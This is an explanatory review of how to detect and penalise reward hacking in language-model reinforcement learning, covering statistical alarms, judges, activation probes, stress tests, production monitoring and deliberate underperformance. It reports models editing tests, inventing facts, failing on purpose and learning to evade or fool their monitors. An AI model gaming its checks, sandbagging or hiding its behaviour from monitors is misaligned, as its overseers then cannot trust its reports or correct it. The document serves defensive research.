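The alarm goes off when the running total, C, exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k from each reading stops ordinary noise from building up, and the total never falls below zero. With k = 0.25 and readings of 0.9, 0.1, 1.2 and −0.4, the total goes from 0 to 0.65, 0.50, 1.45 and 0.80. A lasting rise of half a standard deviation adds an average of 0.25 to the total per check.

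With a limit of 8, this rule gives false alarms about as often as the three-sigma threshold, but it detects the same shift in about 29 checks. At one false alarm per 740 checks, a run of 10,000 checks would still have 13 or 14. The lower half of the table shows how both rules perform when developers make them strict enough for a run that long.

| Rule | Average checks between false alarms | Average checks to detect a lasting rise of half a standard deviation |
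|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3 standard deviations | 740 | 160 |
| Cumulative sum, limit 8 | 740 | 29 |
| Threshold of 4.27 standard deviations | 100,000 | 12,000 |
| Cumulative sum, limit 17.7 | 100,000 | 67 |

The stricter threshold has a more than 40% chance of missing the change throughout a run of 10,000 checks, while the cumulative sum takes only about twice as long as before to detect it. The three-sigma threshold is slightly quicker for a sudden jump of four standard deviations, so it makes sense to use both. As described here, both rules detect only a rise. Variance inflation might lower the training score relative to the reference score, so developers would also need a second running total to detect falls, which doubles the number of false alarms.

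All these figures are correct only if the checks are independent, and in training they aren't. Two checkpoints a few steps apart have nearly the same parameters, so if one scores unusually high, the other probably will too. Suppose each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with every further step. The variance of a long sum is then three times what it would be for independent readings, and the cumulative-sum rule with a limit of 8 gives false alarms more than ten times as often. Smoothing the readings first makes this worse. A moving average that keeps 90% of its previous value at each step has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring readings even if the original data were independent.

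Developers can make successive readings less correlated by leaving more steps between checks, though this delays detection. They can also predict each reading from the previous one and monitor only the prediction errors. The safest approach is to test the alarm rule on several runs that an audit found clean, and raise its limit until false alarms are rare enough.

### Slow drift

A monitor can also miss a gradual change if its baseline shifts along with the model. Suppose a statistic rises by 0.002 standard deviations per check, and the monitor compares each reading with the average of the previous 100. Each reading will be only about 0.1 standard deviations above that average, below the allowance of 0.25, so the running total won't build up, even though the statistic will have risen by 20 standard deviations after 10,000 checks. With a fixed early baseline, the difference would have reached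 half a standard deviation after 250 checks.

A saved checkpoint makes a better baseline than a list of old scores, because developers can run the early and current models on the same tasks with the same version of the grader, so that changes in the tasks or software affect both. Developers can also compare the two models' responses directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues point out that a single response may look fine, and that an exploit may become visible only when someone compares early responses with late ones.

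Many statistics also change during healthy training. Scores rise, and reward variance often falls as the model masters more tasks. The monitor should therefore compare the change since the early checkpoint with the change in a clean run over the same period. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to model parameters in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They found that the main directions of the updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. When they restricted updates to directions taken from clean training, the model took longer to start exploiting shortcuts.

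An early checkpoint is a useful baseline only if gaming hasn't already begun. In the run where gaming began earliest, a checkpoint from step 100 would have been too late. The false passes that Zhang studied were there from the beginning, so comparing the model with any earlier version would have shown no change. Before using a checkpoint as a baseline, developers should independently check a sample of its rewarded responses.

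## Can monitors that read the model's behaviour catch gaming, and do they last?

Developers can tell from scores and variances that a run has changed, but they need monitors that read the rollouts to find out what the model is doing differently. Some of these monitors catch nearly all cheating in the settings where researchers have tested them. They become less reliable when training rewards the model for evading them, and nobody has tested them on variance inflation.

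*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) proposed detecting aberrant policies as a research task. Its baseline detectors measured how far an unknown policy's action probabilities were from those of a trusted policy. This requires a policy that the developers already trust, and distance alone can't show whether the unknown policy is better or worse. With language models, a monitor can also read the model's text and its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it writes.

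| Monitor | Input | Decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Text of a rollout, sometimes with test results | Flags the rollout if its suspicion score passes a threshold | One more model call per rollout |
| Activation probe | Activations recorded during the rollout | A small classifier turns them into a score | Labelled examples, then a few milliseconds per rollout |
| Stress test | A response and altered versions of it | Flags the response if irrelevant changes move its score | Several extra gradings per response |
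| Human audit | A sample of rollouts | A person's judgement | Hours of reading |

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files. When checked against human review, a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection very little.

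### Reading activations as the model writes

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for coding agents from 173,561 recorded attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model. The model had up to three turns to write a program that passed a set of visible tests, and in one version of the task it could also edit the tests. For 136,900 attempts, another language model judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as an altered test or an answer copied into the code. The rest had failed the visible tests without changing them, so a rule labelled them honest. One person, helped by a language model, checked 305 of the labels and agreed with 97%.

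The team trained small classifiers on about three quarters of the attempts and tested them on the rest, which came from different problems. The table gives each monitor's AUC, the chance that it scores a random shortcut above a random honest attempt at the same problem. Guessing at random would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Monitor | AUC | Added time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The 8-billion-parameter model, prompted to act as judge | 0.785 | 36 ms |
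| Word-frequency classifier | 0.953 | 0.8 ms |
| Probe that reads activations after asking the model if it was truthful | 0.993 | 31 ms |
| HackTrace, activations only | 0.987 | 3 ms |
| HackTrace, activations and features of the final files | 0.997 | 8 ms |

The full version of HackTrace caught 99% of shortcuts at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest attempts. About a fifth of the test attempts contained a shortcut, so roughly 96% of its alarms would be correct. But shortcuts were common because the prompts told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When the prompt didn't invite cheating and the tests were read-only, about 1% of attempts contained a shortcut. If the monitor were just as accurate in that setting, about half of its alarms would be false.

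A monitor trained only on successful cheating learns to treat failed attempts to cheat as honest. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained this way had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65, and most ranked shortcuts below honest work. When Jiang and colleagues labelled the behaviour itself, whether or not it succeeded, the same monitors' AUCs rose above 0.94. A monitor for deliberate failure would also need labels based on behaviour, because an agent that fails on purpose gives up reward as part of its method.

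### Stress tests and statistical detectors

An evaluator stress test changes a response's formatting but not its content, then grades it again. This can expose the grader's errors, but the aim here is to find out whether the model exploits them. If a high score drops, the model may have learned to please the grader.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that stress tests caught 81.7% of reward hacking in reinforcement learning and that 78.4% of their alarms were correct. However, an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same two figures for a different method, a set of six statistical detectors. Two methods are unlikely to match so exactly, so the figures are weak evidence for stress tests.

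The earlier version describes its experiment in more detail. The team collected 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, using five training algorithms. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. The best general-purpose anomaly detector in the comparison caught 67.1% of the hacking, and 72.4% of its alarms were correct. The six detectors added less than 5% to the computation. Their results imply that the six flagged about 6% of honest episodes, so if only 1% of episodes involved hacking, about seven in eight alarms would be false.

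Two of the six detectors compare the training reward with a measure of the true objective, so they automate the reference-score check. Another looks for unusual statistics, including variance, in the rewards of a single episode. This is the closest any of these monitors comes to tracking reward variance, but it would miss inflated variance across a prompt's 16 rollouts if each rollout earned an ordinary reward.

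### Monitoring in a production run

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes monitoring at a much larger scale. The larger of its two models has 1.02 trillion parameters. Each training step uses about 25,000 rollouts (16 for each of 1,568 prompts), and a variance filter like DAPO's discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward.

The checks begin before training. Xiaomi removes leaked solutions from its coding environments and blocks network access to published fixes. For tasks with a reference solution, it runs the tests eight times and requires the same outcomes each time, which removes one source of random reward. A separate agent then searches the environments for ways to cheat. It found many that the company had not seen in earlier training. Engineers kept fixing these loopholes and rerunning the agent until it found no more.

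During training, the company regularly audits rollouts offline and uses the results to repair environments. For most coding tasks, it also has a language model read all the rollouts for a prompt together. This grader can inspect the code and run its own tests, and it ranks the successful solutions by quality. If it confirms that a rollout relied on a leaked or outside answer, the system sets that rollout's reward to zero and recalculates the advantages for the whole group.

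All grading, including the quality rankings, took 12.7% of the computing cost of the larger model's reinforcement learning, or about $330,000 of $2.6 million. The share of rollouts with confirmed hacking stayed below 2% throughout training for both models.

### Why a detected share is not the true share

Suppose a share t of rollouts involve hacking, and a monitor flags a share q of those and a share f of honest ones. The detected share is then

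qt + f(1 − t).

If a monitor flags 2% of rollouts as hacks with no false alarms, the true share could be 2.5% with a monitor that catches 80% of hacks, or 10% with one that catches 20%. False alarms raise the flagged share, so a monitor that wrongly flags 2% of honest rollouts would show 2% even with no hacking. The catch rate can also fall as the model changes, so the flagged share could stay flat while hacking spreads.

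Xiaomi's figure probably leaves out some hacking. The grader resets rewards only when it has evidence of an outside or leaked answer, and it checks only groups with mixed results. If all 16 rollouts copied the same leaked fix and passed, the grader wouldn't check them. The filter would drop the group, so it would do no immediate harm, but the hacking would go uncounted unless an offline audit found it.

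To estimate what a monitor misses, developers can audit a random sample of the rollouts it didn't flag. If people check 300 and find no hacking, they can be 95% confident that the share among unflagged rollouts is below about 1%. In a run of Xiaomi's size, 1% would still be 250 rollouts per step. Reading 300 would also take a lot of work, because each rollout has more than 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. Auditors would need a language model's help, as they did for HackTrace, and may then miss the same hacking it does.

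### When the verdict becomes part of the reward

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied the effects of penalising detected hacking. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in three environments where it learned to cheat without being prompted to. In a coding environment, it could replace the tests. In a medical chat, it could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. When it wrote biographies, it could raise its score by inventing facts.

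They ran each experiment ten times with two kinds of monitor. One was an activation probe trained on data from other settings. The other was a 235-billion-parameter judge that had a general description of reward hacking but no information about the loophole. They set each monitor's threshold to flag about 5% of honest responses.

In the coding environment, all ten runs without a monitor learned to cheat. When the team penalised responses that a monitor flagged, most runs still learned to cheat. The team built artificial monitors by reversing a random 10% or 30% of the correct labels. These worked as well as the real monitors or better, even though the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. The artificial monitors' errors were random, so the model had no pattern to exploit.

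The team's expected rewards show why evasion matters. A cheating response earns 3.5 points, 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flag costs 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns an average of

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest response passes about 35% of the time and has a 10% chance of a false alarm, so it earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

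Honesty earns more reward than cheating, but only while the monitor catches more than 75% of cheating. If the model learned to evade the monitor half the time, cheating would earn 2 points on average. In three of the team's runs, the judge's accuracy on the model's responses fell by 43% over training.

The model got past the monitors in different ways. In the probe runs, it first settled on forms of cheating that the probe already tended to miss. Its activations then changed so that the probe missed more, although the model's only access to the probe was through its reward. In the judge runs, cheating responses more often included text that made them look legitimate. Wong and colleagues cite work that found the same problem with monitors that read a model's reasoning, where penalties could leave the behaviour in place and train the model to conceal it.

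### How large should the penalty be?

Wong and colleagues measured how much of the reward came from the monitor by dividing its average penalty in the first 20 steps by the average of the other rewards. Fewer runs ended in hacking when this ratio was higher (correlation −0.65). Small or rare penalties had no effect, and the model still learned to hack.

Large penalties carried a different risk. In the probe runs, a higher ratio went with a larger change in the activations the probe relied on, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). With the heaviest penalty, which also rose with the probe's or judge's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave almost only wrong answers, because avoiding the monitor raised the reward more than solving the problem did.

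The HackTrace experiments confirm the lower limit on the penalty. Jiang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and subtracted a weight times the monitor's score (0 to 1). The table shows their results on held-out problems for one version of the monitor.

| Penalty weight | Reward for a fully detected shortcut | Shortcuts among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
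|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | −9 | 3% | 27% |

An honest failure earns 0, so at a weight of 0.5 the model earns more by cheating and getting caught than by failing honestly. At a weight of 1, the two earn the same, and only a weight above 1 makes detected cheating earn less than an honest failure.

In these experiments, a weight of 10 did not lead to widespread evasion, and the monitor stayed accurate, most likely because of its training data. HackTrace was trained on more than 100,000 attempts by the same model at the same kind of task, while the probe that failed in the other study was trained on data from different settings. A probe that Wong and colleagues trained on cheating from their own coding environment also suppressed cheating. The activations still drifted in runs with a new random seed, so the probe might not have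 kept working much longer. The HackTrace runs lasted at most 360 steps, and its developers didn't test it against deliberate attacks.

A gentler option, screening, drops flagged rollouts from the update instead of penalising them. The model then gets no direct reward for changing its activations, and they did not drift in the probe runs. But rollouts with cheating that the probe missed stayed in the batch and earned reward, so the model still learned to cheat in some runs. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

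Screening also prevents a monitor's false alarms from creating reward variance, which matters when a variance filter is in use. Suppose a model solves a task in all 16 rollouts and a monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest responses. If a flag lowers the reward, there is a 56% chance that at least one rollout will score below the others. The filter would then keep a mastered task, just as it does with a faulty grader. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance is still 15%. Screening drops the flagged rollouts, so the remaining rewards are equal. Developers who prefer penalties can avoid the problem by calculating the variance before applying them.

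Wong and colleagues used what they had learned to improve the monitors in the other two environments, mainly with lower thresholds, easier problems and a stronger judge. A simple judge penalty had done nothing to stop the invented facts in biographies, but the improved one suppressed them completely. The improved probe reduced them by only nine percentage points. It caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run. Across all three environments, no method removed hacking entirely without some loss of performance.

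### Should some monitors stay out of training?

A monitor that never affects the reward puts no pressure on the model to evade it, so it should give a more accurate picture of the run. One HackTrace experiment penalised the model using the word-frequency classifier from the earlier table. By step 240, the classifier's AUC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14 and it was missing 339 of 344 shortcuts. An activation monitor that had played no part in that run flagged 96% of them. Developers who relied on the classifier alone would have concluded that the cheating had almost stopped, when nearly half of the passing rollouts involved it.

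The main argument against holding a monitor out of training is that its findings then can't correct the model. If the monitor catches cheating and the developers do nothing, training keeps rewarding the cheating. Holding a monitor out may also protect it less than expected. Wong and colleagues found that what fooled one language-model judge also fooled others. On runs where the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges that had taken no part in training fell by 30 to 34%.

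The two results are compatible if the held-out monitor has to be a different kind of monitor from the one used in training. An activation monitor did not share the word-frequency classifier's blind spots, whereas judges that all read the same text had similar weaknesses. There is only one experiment on each side, but they favour using a judge for penalties and holding out a probe, or the reverse. This would add little computing time, since HackTrace added about 0.1 seconds to a 107-second training step.

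Developers must also decide how to respond when the held-out monitor raises an alarm. If they repair the environment, as Xiaomi does after its offline audits, the repair doesn't reward the model for hiding its behaviour. If they restart the run repeatedly until the monitor stays quiet, they select for models that it can't catch, though far more weakly than thousands of training updates against the monitor would. Xiaomi's online grader is not held out, since its verdicts change the reward. The low rate of gaming it detected would be more convincing if a separate monitor had found a similar rate.

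### What would catch variance inflation?

All these monitors look for something wrong in individual rollouts, but variance inflation may not be visible there. A deliberate failure can look like an honest mistake, and a failed gamble looks like bad luck. Suppose a model that can solve a task nine times in ten fails eight of 16 attempts. No single failure is suspicious, but a model of that ability would fail eight or more times by chance in only about one group in 16,000. The monitor therefore has to examine the whole group, and it needs a separate estimate of the model's ability, for example from an earlier checkpoint.

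A judge would have to compare the failed rollouts with the successful ones. It might detect that the model keeps abandoning a method that works, for no apparent reason, or that the rollouts differ only in the result of a random action. Xiaomi's grader already reads groups with mixed results, which are the ones a variance filter keeps. The grader would need different instructions, because it currently checks for leaked answers and for differences in quality among the solutions that passed.

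A probe would have to detect that the model represents the right answer while it writes a wrong one. There are no known cases to train it on, so developers would have to create examples, perhaps by instructing a model to fail half the time at tasks it can solve. What the probe learns from these examples may not carry over to real training, since the probe that caught 68% of hacks in its training data caught 30% in the actual run. But the probe wouldn't need to be reliable on single rollouts. If deliberate failure raised its score by half a standard deviation, the average over 16 failed rollouts would be two standard errors above normal, and the average over 64 would be four, provided the errors were independent.

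Stress tests would have to change the task instead of the response. To look for deliberate failure, developers could vary whether the prompt says the results will influence later training, and check whether the pass rate changes. To look for gambling, they could remove the suspect action. If the variance disappears but the average reward stays the same, the action was only adding randomness. Each test needs a new group of rollouts, so it makes sense only for prompts that other signals have already flagged.

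Human auditors would have to sample whole groups to compare rollouts from the same prompt. Three hundred rollouts chosen at random from a step of 25,000 would include few that share a prompt, whereas 19 complete groups would allow these comparisons with about the same amount of reading.

Xiaomi's remedy of setting the reward to zero would not work on deliberate failures, because they already earn zero. When rewards are 0 or 1, further training with a reliable grader should correct these failures. More training won't remove variance caused by luck, so developers should keep tasks with that kind of variance out of the variance ranking until they have fixed the source of the randomness.
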